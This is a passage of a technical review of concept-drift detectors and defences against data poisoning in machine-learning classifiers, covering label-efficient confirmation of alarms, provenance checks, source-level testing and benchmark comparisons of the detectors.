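where M0 is the accuracy on clean data and M is the accuracy on poisoned data. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.10. A lower score should therefore be better, but the tables rank the highest scores first. Taken literally, they would mean that RRBM-DD lost up to 95% of its accuracy when labels were flipped. The researchers' own description contradicts this, since they report no sharp decline on any stream, even with 25% of labels flipped.

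The tables may instead show the share of accuracy that remained, but that is not the stated definition. The formula for combining the levels does not fit the reported scores either. It takes a weighted sum of the levels, with weights that add up to 1, and then divides it by the number of levels. With five equally weighted levels, the combined score could not exceed 0.2, yet the scores on fully labelled streams range from 0.17 to 0.95. The published journal version repeats both formulas.

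Not all of the reported average ranks match the listed scores. With flipped labels and full labelling, ECDD's average rank calculated from the scores is about 5.2 out of 6, but Korycki and Krawczyk report 4.12. RRBM-DD is first by both the calculated and reported ranks.

Some of the results for false concepts are also hard to explain. On a stream of 9.6 million protein records with two classes, EDDM scored 0.18. If that is the share of accuracy that remained, the decision tree was wrong on at least 82% of the examples, far worse than guessing. Even 100 false concepts would add only 25,000 examples, about 0.3% of the stream, so a tree that kept learning from the rest should have had time to recover between attacks. Korycki and Krawczyk report accuracy worse than a random guess and suggest that the false concepts took over the tree's updates, but that does not explain why the effect lasted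 so long.

Because of these problems, the size of RRBM-DD's advantage is uncertain. The consistent ranking is some evidence that its protections help, at least against the kinds of poison in the tests. The researchers measured the accuracy of the decision tree, not whether the alarms matched real drifts, so the scores don't measure how often the detector raises false alarms or how long it takes to notice an attack.

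The flipped labels made up a constant share of the stream and the false concepts came in short blocks, so neither type of poison built up gradually. Some of the artificial streams did contain gradual or incremental drift, but that drift was natural. The poison was also not designed to defeat any particular detector. A random label flip is often easy to recognise as an error, but an attacker could choose examples that the network reconstructs well.

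Tests against attackers who target only the classifier would not establish whether the drift detector can withstand poisoning either. Yang and colleagues studied evasion and poisoning in malware detection and found that attacks work differently on drift detectors than on the classifiers they accompany.

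## Confirming an alarm with few labels and records of data origin

After an alarm, the operator knows that a statistic has changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate or whether somebody caused the change deliberately. A sample of correct labels can show whether accuracy has fallen. Establishing intent usually requires *side information*, which is anything the operator knows besides the inputs and their labels, such as a record's source or arrival time.

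### The price of confirming a small harm

Suppose a spam filter used to classify 95% of mail correctly, and the operator wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 93%. The operator labels n random messages and runs a test with a 5% chance of confirming a fall that hasn't happened and an 80% chance of confirming a real one. The number of labels is about

n = (1.645√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84√(p1(1 − p1)))² / (p0 − p1)²

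where p0 is the old accuracy and p1 the new one. Here n is about 820. With the 500 labels that MD3 requests after an alarm, this test would confirm the fall only about 64% of the time. A fall to 85% takes about 44 labels, or 52 by an exact calculation, because the formula is rough when there are so few mistakes.

Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Confirming a fall from 95% to 94.5% takes about 12,100 labels. All these figures assume that the operator knows the old accuracy exactly. If the operator instead estimates it from a labelled sample of the same size as the new one, confirming a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 1,740 labels in each sample.

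Knowing which messages to check can save most of this work. Suppose the fall to 94.5% comes entirely from one kind of message that makes up 1% of mail, and accuracy on those messages has dropped from 95% to 45%. The operator could label five of them and treat two or more mistakes as confirmation. This rule would catch the drop 87% of the time and falsely confirm one about 2% of the time.

### Which messages to label

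Labelling random messages gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but most of the labels go to messages the filter already classifies correctly. Labelling messages near the decision boundary finds mistakes faster. However, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Active Testing* (2021) that the messages a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average, so the error rate among them overestimates the overall error rate.

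Suppose 10% of mail falls inside the margin. The filter misclassifies 30% of that mail and 2% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 4.8%. If the operator uses 90 of 100 labels on mail inside the margin, the expected error rate among the labelled messages is 27.2%. The operator can correct this bias by weighting each label by the inverse of the message's chance of selection. Here, that means calculating the error rate separately inside and outside the margin, then weighting each rate by its share of all mail. The expected result is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%.

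Weighting removes the bias, but *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that it also adds variance. The best split here puts about a quarter of the labels inside the margin:

| Labels inside / outside the margin | Expected error rate before weighting | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, about 10 / 90 | 4.8% | 2.1 points |
| 27 / 73 | 9.6% | 1.7 points |
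| 50 / 50 | 16.0% | 1.9 points |
| 90 / 10 | 27.2% | 4.0 points |

In the last row, ten labels represent 90% of the mail, so a single mistake among them adds nine percentage points to the estimate. If the operator labels nothing outside the margin, no weighting can correct the estimate, and an attacker whose messages the filter confidently misclassifies would go unnoticed.

Kossen and colleagues give a weight for labels chosen one at a time from a fixed pool:

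v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M the total number of labels, m the position of this label in the sequence, and q the probability with which the operator chose this example at that step. If every remaining example is equally likely to be chosen, v is 1. The estimate is the average of v times the loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It is most precise when q is proportional to the expected loss. Kossen and colleagues recommend predicting that loss with a separate model or an ensemble rather than the deployed model alone, because the deployed model's predictions cannot differ from the ones being tested.

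Disagreements between models are especially useful for choosing which one to deploy. Suppose the operator retrains the filter after an alarm, and the old and new versions disagree on 4% of mail. With two classes, exactly one version is right in each disagreement. If the new version is right in 75% of them, it is 0.04 × (0.75 − 0.25), or two percentage points, more accurate overall. Distinguishing 75% from 50% takes about 23 labeled disagreements, and a random sample would need about 575 messages to include that many. PORTAL, the method in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), similarly uses each label to judge every candidate model on the same input, and all label requests share one budget. This comparison shows which model is better, but both may be less accurate than the filter was before.

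### Supplementing true labels with synthetic ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the need for true labels by having a second model label the rest of the data. Their method, PPRM, measures the deployed model's error rate against these synthetic labels, then uses a few true labels to estimate how far off that rate is. Suppose the error rate measured with synthetic labels is 6% on the unlabelled data and 7% on the labelled examples, where the true rate is 9%. The corrected estimate is then 6% + (9% − 7%) = 8%. PPRM can also give the synthetic labels less weight if they are unreliable.

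PPRM raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It guarantees a limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm, but most of the experiments set that limit at 25%, which is high.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the model passed the limit at step 280, PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, and the label-only monitor did so at about step 530. Better synthetic labels helped, but the gains were modest. Like DDM, PPRM reacts slowly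 to a decline that follows a long stable period.

### Wasting the labelling budget

If every alarm triggers a request for labels, an attacker can use up the label budget by sending harmless messages that set off the detector. An operator who can get 10,000 labels a year and needs 820 to check each alarm could check only 12 alarms a year. Sethi and Kantardzic also warn that false alarms erode trust in the detector, which might lead the operator to ignore a later alarm about real poison.

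An attacker can take up more of the labels when the operator chooses messages near the margin. Suppose the attacker sends 2% of the mail and all of it falls inside the margin, along with 10% of everyone else's. With random selection, 2% of the labels would go to the attacker's messages, but with selection inside the margin, 17% would. If the operator chose only messages on which two models disagree, and the models normally disagree on 1% of mail, an attacker whose messages all caused disagreement could take up 67% of the labels. The operator can limit this by reserving some labels for random messages and capping the number from each source.

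A sequential test can also reduce the number of labels needed by checking after each one whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. To distinguish 95% accuracy from 93%, Abraham Wald's sequential test would need on average about 400 labels if accuracy were still 95% and about 510 if it had fallen to 93%.

### Why the speed of a change does not reveal intent

A confirmed fall in accuracy may still have a harmless cause. Guidance on AI data security from US agencies and their partners, published in May 2025 and available from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, treats poisoned data and data drift as separate risks. According to CPO Magazine, it associates drift with a slow decline in accuracy and poisoning with sharp spikes in problems. That rule would miss an attacker who poisons the data slowly, and it could mistake a spike caused by a harmless software update for poisoning. The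 guidance also recommends tracking where data comes from, which is more useful against slow poisoning.

### Testing new data on a trusted sample

If the operator has a small sample with labels known to be correct, they can test whether training on new data makes the model classify that sample less accurately. Nelson and colleagues used this test in a spam filter defence called *reject on negative impact*, or RONI. RONI draws 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from the filter's initial mail, then trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message. It does this for five different draws. If adding the message causes too many extra mistakes on average, RONI leaves it out of the training data.

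The researchers tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the attack that fills messages with huge lists of words, each repeated 15 times. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message without a false alarm.

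This was an easy test because the attack messages were enormous and each made up about 5% of its small training set. The researchers also identified the threshold from the same results. In a slow attack, a poisoned message of ordinary length might do no more damage than a normal spam message. RONI failed against attacks on one particular future message, because the trusted sample may contain nothing similar to that message.

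### Testing one source at a time

Poisoned records may be easier to detect in groups than one at a time. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues group records by source, such as a user account or a sensor. For each source, their method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another without that source's records. If the second model is more accurate on a trusted sample, the method drops the source before testing the next. It needs far fewer training runs than RONI because it tests sources instead of single records.

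A second version works without a trusted sample. It splits each source's records between training and evaluation, and tests a source by removing its records from both parts. An example with 200 clean records and 30 poisoned ones shows why both removals are needed. Removing the poisoned records from the training data moved the decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to its true position of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation data still contained false labels that the poisoned model had learned to match. Removing the poisoned records from the evaluation data as well raised accuracy to 93%.

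The researchers tested the version with a trusted sample on data from simulated devices. Poisoning 200 of the 1,000 training records reduced accuracy by about 20% on average. The defence needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and with 280 it removed the poison almost perfectly. A later version of RONI did poorly even with larger trusted samples.

Another experiment varied the share of devices under the attacker's control. These are the accuracies, in percent, with 50 records per device:

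| Compromised devices | No defence | Later version of RONI | Testing by source | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 40% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 73.8 | 92.7 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

In the first row, testing by source did worse than no defence. One likely reason is that the method drops a source after any improvement, however small, so it can discard honest sources by chance. The researchers note that such mistakes are harmful when each source supplies many records. The jump to 83.3% in the fourth row is also odd and suggests the results are noisy. In every test, compromised devices sent only poison and honest ones sent none, which is the easiest case for grouping.

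### One bad source in fifty

Now suppose attackers have poisoned 1% of all records, and all the poison comes from one source that supplies 2% of the data, so half of that source's records are poisoned. Assume that the poison consists of false labels, that 1% of honest labels are wrong, and that an expert can recognise a wrong label.

Across the whole dataset, poisoning raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to about 2%. By the formula above, confirming this takes about 810 random checks, and the operator still wouldn't know which source was responsible. If there are 50 sources of equal size, the operator could instead check five records from each, or 250 in total, and flag any source with at least two wrong labels. This would catch the bad source about 82% of the time, with about a 5% chance of flagging at least one honest source.

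Testing the source's effect on accuracy would be harder. Suppose removing the source corrects the model's predictions on 1% of mail and spoils none. A trusted sample of 280 messages would contain about three of the corrected ones. If removing a harmless source is equally likely to correct or spoil a prediction, three changed predictions would all be corrections by chance one time in eight. With 50 sources to test, the operator would need about ten corrections and no new mistakes, which would require a trusted sample of about 1,000 messages.

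Grouping no longer helps if the same poison is spread evenly over all 50 sources, because each would have about 2% wrong labels. Confirming that in a single source would take about 810 checks, as many as for the whole dataset. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker can pose as many users. The operator may then need to group accounts by something harder to obtain in large numbers, such as payment details. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest grouping records by location or a device's firmware version.

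### Using confirmed poison to find more

Once an investigation has found some poisoned examples, they can help locate the rest. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network trained on separate images to measure how similar each training example is to a few verified ones. It estimates the chance that an example is poisoned from a weighted average of the verified examples, giving more weight to similar ones, and removes the example if the estimate is at least 50%.

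On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned, SAGE used only 22 verified images (two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images). Against three types of attack that altered images but not labels, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed no more than 2% of the dataset. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

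SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the clean examples included the same number from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers chose the examples without regard to class.

Finding the first two poisoned images could take the most work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, inspectors who recognised every poisoned image would need about 200 random checks on average. But Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, found that people did little better than chance when an attack left the labels intact. Han and colleagues reported that inspectors missed over 86% of such poison. At that rate, the search would take more than 1,400 checks on average.

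When the model has made a suspicious mistake, the operator can instead work backwards from it. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes tracing a misclassification to the training examples responsible, then using records of data origin to find their source. This could help with the targeted attacks that RONI misses, but only after the damage has appeared.

### Comparing times of arrival

Arrival times can reveal coordination between records that look unrelated. If 100 suspect messages arrived at random times during a week, fewer than one on average would fall in the hour before the weekly retraining. Sixty in that hour would suggest a common cause, though the cause could be innocent, such as a scheduled mailing. An attacker might choose such a moment deliberately. According to CPO Magazine, false edits made just before someone copies a website's data may enter the copy before moderators remove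 them.

Wang and Feizi use time to limit the damage as well. In their simplest scheme, the operator trains a new classifier each month on that month's data alone, and the latest 24 classifiers vote on each prediction. If 18 vote for spam and six against, an attack that lasted five months could change at most five votes, so spam would still win by at least 13 to 11. This holds however many records the attacker added during those months.

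They tested the scheme on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. For a sizeable share of the headlines, they could guarantee that no attack lasting up to about six to nine months would change the prediction, but a slow attack could last longer than that. The scheme reduced accuracy only slightly from a baseline that was itself only 54%.

The method assumes that an attacker can choose when to submit data but cannot forge its arrival time. This assumption is safer if the operator records when each item first arrived instead of relying on a date supplied with it.

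### When source records or trusted samples mislead

Source records can be authentic even when the data is poisoned. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes cryptographic checks on where training data came from and whether anyone has altered it. These checks make records harder to forge, but someone who takes over a trusted account can still submit poisoned data. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of some web-scale image datasets by buying expired domains listed in them. The addresses would not have changed, so the operator would also need to track who owns each domain.

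A trusted sample can become outdated. In the example of the reader who buys a home and starts planning a holiday, a sample from before the purchase would mark articles on holiday homes as irrelevant. Training on the reader's new preferences would reduce accuracy on that sample, so RONI might reject the data needed to update the model. Data on some topics also become outdated faster than data on others. In Wang and Feizi's tests, training on the latest year of headlines instead of the latest month reduced accuracy on world news from 59% to 26% but raised it on travel from 52% to 62%.

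Keeping a sample current requires new labels. Replacing 280 examples every three months would take 1,120 labels a year. Copying unchecked recent training data into the sample would take less work, but could let poison in. Zeng and colleagues found that one detector's success rate fell from 99.95% to 3.11% when one of its 100 trusted images was poisoned. Another defence was less fragile. With 20 mislabelled images among 100, accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, compared with 70% without the defence.

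### Combining several monitors

Begoli (2023), in *Poster*, describes ToxWatch, an early-stage design that combines monitors for inputs, adversarial drift and model performance. A DEBS (2023) conference slide also lists a component for establishing what is normal. Neither the abstract nor the slide reports detection or false-alarm rates, so they don't show whether the combination works.

The rule for combining the alarms would affect both false alarms and missed attacks. If three independent monitors each gave a false alarm on 1% of days, acting on any single alarm would cause false alarms on about 3% of days. Requiring two alarms on the same day would reduce that to about 0.03%, but would miss an attack that set off only one monitor. In practice the monitors would not be independent, because one harmless batch of unusual mail could set off all three.

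## How the detectors compare in controlled tests

Each family of detectors needs different information and has different blind spots:

| Signal | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled errors | True labels soon after each prediction | Changes that make the model less accurate | Changes that leave the error rate the same, and false labels that the model has learned to match | Reacts late, because long averages dilute a slow rise |
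| Input density | A reference sample of inputs | Changes in the inputs, harmful or not | Changes in the labels alone, and small changes among many features | Works best with a fixed reference, because neighbouring windows look alike |
| Margin density | A classifier and its normal margin density, plus labels to confirm alarms | Inputs moving into or out of the uncertain region | Confident mistakes, and changes in the labels alone | Small increases add up against a fixed reference, but few tests cover this |
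| Disagreement between two models | A second model, ideally with different features | Inputs that the two models classify differently | Inputs that fool both models, and changes in the labels alone | A slow rise can show if both models stay fixed, but models that keep training may adapt together |

A fair comparison requires streams in which someone knows when the drift happened, and those are rare.

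### Scoring an alarm

Researchers can generate artificial streams and control every change in them, but Cerqueira and colleagues warn that these streams often have simplified distributions and unrealistic drifts. Researchers can also judge a detector indirectly, by the accuracy of a classifier that retrains after each alarm. The classifier predicts each example before learning from it, a procedure called *prequential evaluation*.

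Frequent retraining often raises accuracy by itself, so higher accuracy does not prove that the detector found any drift. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) tested seven detectors on 11 real streams, using only the inputs to detect drift. Accuracy generally rose with the number of alarms, until the classifier restarted so often that it had too little data to learn from. In a stream of outdoor objects from 40 classes, repeating the previous label is right about 90% of the time. Constant alarms help there because they make the classifier forget everything but the latest class.

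A measure called *lift-per-drift* is meant to correct for this by dividing the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms. A detector that adds six percentage points with three alarms scores 2, while one that adds eight points with 40 alarms scores 0.2. Lukats and colleagues found that this measure has the opposite bias and favours detectors that rarely raise an alarm. On seven of the 11 streams, settings that did well on accuracy tended to do badly on lift-per-drift.

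If the drift times are known, researchers can score the alarms directly. *Recall* is the share of drifts that the detector catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that catches every drift but has a precision of only 7% gets an F1 score of 0.13.

F1 does not measure delay. The *mean time ratio* includes it by dividing the average gap between false alarms by the average delay, then multiplying by the share of drifts caught. Lukats and colleagues could use it on only one of their real streams, a set of insect wing-beat recordings with five sudden drifts. D3, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new, scored highest, at 105, although it missed three of the five drifts. Its score was high because it averaged more than 20,000 examples between false alarms. BNDM, which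 tests each feature separately, caught all five drifts and scored 34.

The mean time ratio is also undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so an excellent detector may get no score. On one artificial stream, four of the seven detectors caught all 30 drifts but got no score for this reason.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, propose a score that avoids this problem:

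recall × precision × (1 − average delay / longest permitted delay)

Suppose a detector catches eight of ten drifts, raises two false alarms and takes a quarter of the permitted time on average. Its score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. Further alarms for a drift it has already caught don't lower its score.

Detection of gradual drift is harder to score because the change doesn't happen at a single moment. Cerqueira and colleagues accept any alarm from the start of the drift until a set number of examples after its end. Iovine and colleagues accept alarms only within a fixed number of examples after the start. If a drift lasts 2,500 examples and the limit in the second rule is 1,000, an alarm 1,500 examples after the start is correct under the first rule and false under the second.

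### Sudden and gradual drift in real data

Cerqueira and colleagues inserted drift at known times into seven real datasets, including electricity prices, weather records and gas-sensor readings. They first shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then introduced one of four kinds of change at a random point in the second half. A *label swap* gives every example of one class the label of another, and a *feature permutation* reorders the features. The other two remove examples, either from one class or wherever a chosen feature exceeds its earlier median.

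In the gradual versions, the chance that the change affects an example rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 examples. The researchers ran each combination 50 times with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from a stream. They chose each detector's settings using the other six datasets, so that no detector was tuned on the data used to test it.

The table gives each detector's average F1 rank out of 14, first for sudden and then for gradual drift. A rank of 1 is best.

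| Detector | Values removed | Features permuted | Class reduced | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 / 5.9 | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 1.9 |
| STEPD | 3.4 / 5.4 | 3.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 5.2 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| ABCD | 8.1 / 11.7 | 3.9 / 4.1 | 8.0 / 9.8 | 3.6 / 5.1 |
| HDDM, weighted | 7.1 / 5.5 | 6.9 / 6.3 | 5.8 / 5.2 | 6.0 / 5.4 |
| HDDM, average | 7.4 / 9.7 | 5.6 / 7.9 | 6.3 / 7.8 | 5.4 / 10.5 |
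| ADWIN | 4.1 / 6.0 | 7.6 / 11.2 | 4.1 / 6.8 | 7.1 / 7.9 |
| GMA | 9.0 / 3.9 | 7.7 / 6.6 | 8.7 / 6.1 | 7.3 / 4.7 |
| RDDM | 6.6 / 4.7 | 10.2 / 6.4 | 7.9 / 6.6 | 9.1 / 5.3 |
| STUDD | 6.4 / 4.2 | 6.8 / 7.6 | 9.9 / 7.1 | 9.6 / 8.1 |
| DDM | 7.3 / 6.1 | 11.4 / 9.4 | 6.0 / 4.7 | 9.9 / 8.1 |
| CUSUM | 5.6 / 6.3 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 6.1 / 7.3 | 9.2 / 9.7 |
| ABCD(X) | 12.7 / 13.0 | 1.0 / 3.3 | 13.1 / 13.0 | 13.1 / 13.1 |
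| Page-Hinkley | 13.1 / 10.9 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 11.6 / 9.7 | 10.1 / 11.1 |
| ECDD | 9.7 / 11.7 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 9.4 / 10.6 | 10.9 / 12.0 |

ABCD(X) monitors the inputs and STUDD monitors disagreement between two models. The other 12 detectors monitor the classifier's errors. SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, did best overall.

The results for gradual drift were weak, which the ranks don't show. GMA, a geometric moving average that gives recent errors more weight, ranked first for gradual removal of values. It caught every drift, but only 7% of its alarms were correct. A detector that raised alarms at short, regular intervals, whatever the data, would also catch every drift, and on average over the seven datasets, about 11% of its alarms would fall within the permitted period.

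For gradual label swaps, SEED and STEPD had a precision of 23% and ABCD had 17%. No other detector exceeded 11%. Some detectors that rarely raise an alarm may score low because runs without an alarm count as zero precision. GMA and RDDM caught every gradual label swap, so this can't explain their precision of 8%.

Cerqueira and colleagues concluded that gradual drift is harder to detect than sudden drift. Iovine and colleagues reached the same conclusion after testing ten error-based detectors on 16 streams, some artificial and some from the insect recordings. Most of the streams with gradual drift ranked among the harder ones for the detectors.

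On the artificial streams that Cerqueira and colleagues used as a further check, by contrast, F1 scores were higher for gradual than for sudden drift in 32 of 36 comparisons. Their scoring rule may be part of the reason, because it counts an alarm at any point in the transition as correct, which gives detectors more time when drift is gradual.

### Why the rankings disagree

Iovine and colleagues found no detector that was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most drifts and was among the fastest, along with CUSUM, SEED and both versions of HDDM. However, ADWIN, SEED and RDDM were more prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. OPTWIN and the ECDD chart missed so many drifts that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons.

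A third benchmark gives yet another order. Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, tested nine error-based detectors on 2,760 artificial problems:

| Detector | False alarms per stream without drift | Drifts caught | Precision | Delay in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 3.8 | 34.5% | 7.4% | 2,192 |
| Page-Hinkley | 12.5 | 72.2% | 5.2% | 1,867 |
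| KSWIN | 10.3 | 42.5% | 3.3% | 1,866 |
| DDM | 2.7 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 2,168 |
| HDDM | 41.8 | 76.6% | 1.7% | 1,271 |
| RDDM | 28.0 | 26.0% | 0.9% | 2,027 |
| ECDD | 904.6 | 36.5% | 0.03% | 235 |
| STEPD | 4,628 | 95.8% | 0.01% | 516 |
| EDDM | 62,914 | 95.2% | 0.00% | 15 |

Page-Hinkley has the second-best F1 score here, but it was near the bottom in the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues. STEPD was near the top in those tests but is almost useless here. EDDM's delay of 15 examples doesn't show that it detects drift quickly, because it raised an alarm almost constantly.

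Detector settings explain some of these differences. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute STEPD's good results largely to tuning, while Iovine and colleagues deliberately kept every detector at its default settings. Tuning requires example drifts, so the default results better indicate what an operator without them would get.

A detector's performance also depends on the classifier it monitors. When Cerqueira and colleagues tried five classifiers on label swaps in the electricity data, Page-Hinkley's F1 score was 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with a boosted ensemble, close to the best score of 0.82. The higher score seems at odds with their suggestion that Page-Hinkley has fundamental limitations, which they based on tuning not helping it. In a test by Iovine and colleagues on one stream with gradual drift, DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms with a naive Bayes classifier,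 but only 1,408 with a Hoeffding tree. Its mean time ratio was the best of three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with the Hoeffding tree.

Iovine and colleagues use the same simple classifier for all their main tests, which makes the comparison more even. It divides the feature space into a grid and predicts the most common class among recent examples in the same cell. Because the classifier discards old examples as new ones arrive, it can adapt to a slow drift before its error rate rises much. The results may not apply to a model retrained once a week.

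There may also be a mistake in the third benchmark. Aguiar and Cano's formula sets the error signal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, but DDM is designed for the reverse. If the code follows the formula, DDM was detecting improvements in accuracy instead of declines, which would explain why it caught only 5.5% of the drifts. ADWIN would be unaffected because it detects changes in either direction.

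### Changes that affect part of the data

Aguiar and Cano built the 2,760 problems mainly to compare drifts that affect everything with drifts that affect only some classes or part of a class. This matters for poisoning because an attacker may want to change how a filter treats one kind of message. Their streams had two to ten classes and two to ten features, and included sudden, gradual and incremental drifts.

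Drifts that affected only part of one class were the hardest to detect. ADWIN caught 22% of these, compared with 43% of drifts that transformed several classes completely. Page-Hinkley caught 64% and 76%, respectively. Detection was also harder when the data had more classes, especially when only one of them changed.

Incremental drifts were hard to detect even when they were large. In problems where clusters of examples moved slowly to a new position, ADWIN detected 21% of the drifts, whether some or all of a class's clusters moved. When a new class appeared instead, it detected more than half of the drifts, and in less than half the time. The decision tree could adapt as the clusters moved, which kept its error rate from jumping.

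Responding to an alarm can also do more harm than the drift itself. With ADWIN as the detector, replacing the whole tree after each alarm lowered average accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points compared with a tree that kept learning. The loss was greatest for drifts in part of one class, where most of what the tree had learned was still correct. Replacing only the affected branches raised accuracy by about four points.

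### Detectors that use no labels

The performance of ABCD(X), a label-free detector, depended heavily on the type of change. It caught 96% of sudden feature permutations, with an F1 score of 0.98, the best result in the benchmark. As expected, it caught no label swaps, because they leave the inputs unchanged. But it also caught only 1% of the sudden drifts that removed half the values of a feature, even though they change the inputs a lot.

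A likely reason is that ABCD(X) compresses the inputs and measures how well it can reconstruct them. The examples left after the removal look like ones it has already seen, so it can still reconstruct them well. An attacker who suppressed certain messages instead of adding new ones might go unnoticed in the same way.

STUDD caught 41% of sudden label swaps and 41% of gradual ones, which seems high for a detector that doesn't use true labels. For the gradual swaps, only 6% of its alarms were correct, so many of these detections could be false alarms that happened to fall in the permitted period. The swaps may also have affected the signal STUDD monitors, because the deployed model kept training on the new labels and its predictions changed.

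Lukats and colleagues compare more detectors of this kind, but measure real detection only for sudden drift. On the insect stream with sudden drifts, the detectors' best mean time ratios ranged from 5 to 105. Their best accuracies, which often came from different settings, were all between 65.4% and 66.6%. IBDD, which measures the squared difference between old and new data, had the highest accuracy on that stream but one of the lowest mean time ratios. Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing which of these detectors to trust for an alarm.

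The other insect streams contain slow changes, but the trap temperature that causes the drift never stopped changing. Lukats and colleagues point out that any alarm in such a stream is arguably correct, so false alarms can't be counted. This is also a reason to be cautious about the scores Iovine and colleagues give for slow drift in the insect recordings. Their method counts alarms outside a fixed window as false even if the data is still changing.

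### The missing tests of margin density and poisoning

None of these four benchmarks includes margin density or poisoned data, and three also leave out disagreement between models. The evidence on margin density comes from the original MD3 experiments and a few smaller tests, mostly with natural or simulated drift. The robust Boltzmann-machine detector was tested on poisoned data, but compared only with error-based detectors. Sethi and Kantardzic tested both margin density and disagreement against attackers, but those attacks began at full strength.

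The gradual label swap is the closest substitute for a test of slow label poisoning, because a detector receives the same data whether the meaning of a class is really changing or an attacker is falsely relabelling a growing share of it. SEED, the best detector in that test, caught 59% of the swaps. Each swap eventually covered an entire class and took at most 2,500 examples to complete, whereas an attacker could relabel much less of a class over a much longer period.

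Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the framework of Cerqueira and colleagues. They could restrict the label swap to a small region of one class, spread it over tens of thousands of examples and cap the share of altered records. They would also need to keep the true labels to measure how much the label swap had damaged the model by the time of the alarm.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

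Gower-Winter and colleagues see a more basic problem than poor benchmarks. They argue that drift detection is *ill-posed* because one cannot tell from the data alone whether drift has happened. A detector compares windows of data, and its result depends on the choice of windows.

In their example, the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 rises steadily from 0 to 10. Splitting the period in the middle halves the measured difference and makes each window a mixture with a wider spread than the distribution has at any one time. The distributions at the start and end hardly overlap, but about 8% of the values in each window fall on the other window's side of the midpoint. The detector might still raise an alarm, but it would be comparing the two mixtures rather than the distributions at the start and end.

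Second, they argue that operators can seldom check whether an alarm was right. Many studies therefore treat better accuracy as proof of detection. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a logical fallacy, because frequent retraining could produce the same gain. Finally, a yes-or-no alarm doesn't show where the data changed or whether the change matters.

One study tested whether detectors are useful in practice by comparing 22 methods on 11 streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples. Ten methods paired a detector (DDM, ADWIN, IBDD or one of two versions of D3) with a naive Bayes classifier or a Hoeffding tree, which restarted from scratch after each alarm. Others included an *adaptive random forest*, which has built-in drift detectors, and two ordinary random forests that retrained on a fixed schedule, one on only the latest batch and the other on all the data so far.

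The ordinary forests updated only every 50 to 5,000 examples, so the researchers also ran the adaptive forest on that schedule. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Stream | Best of the ten detector pairs | Adaptive forest, updated after every example | Adaptive forest, updated in batches | Forest retrained on latest batch | Forest retrained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 86.7 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 78.2 |
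| Forest cover | 87.0 | 89.4 | 69.7 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Insects, sudden | 63.7 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| Insects, incremental | 52.8 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
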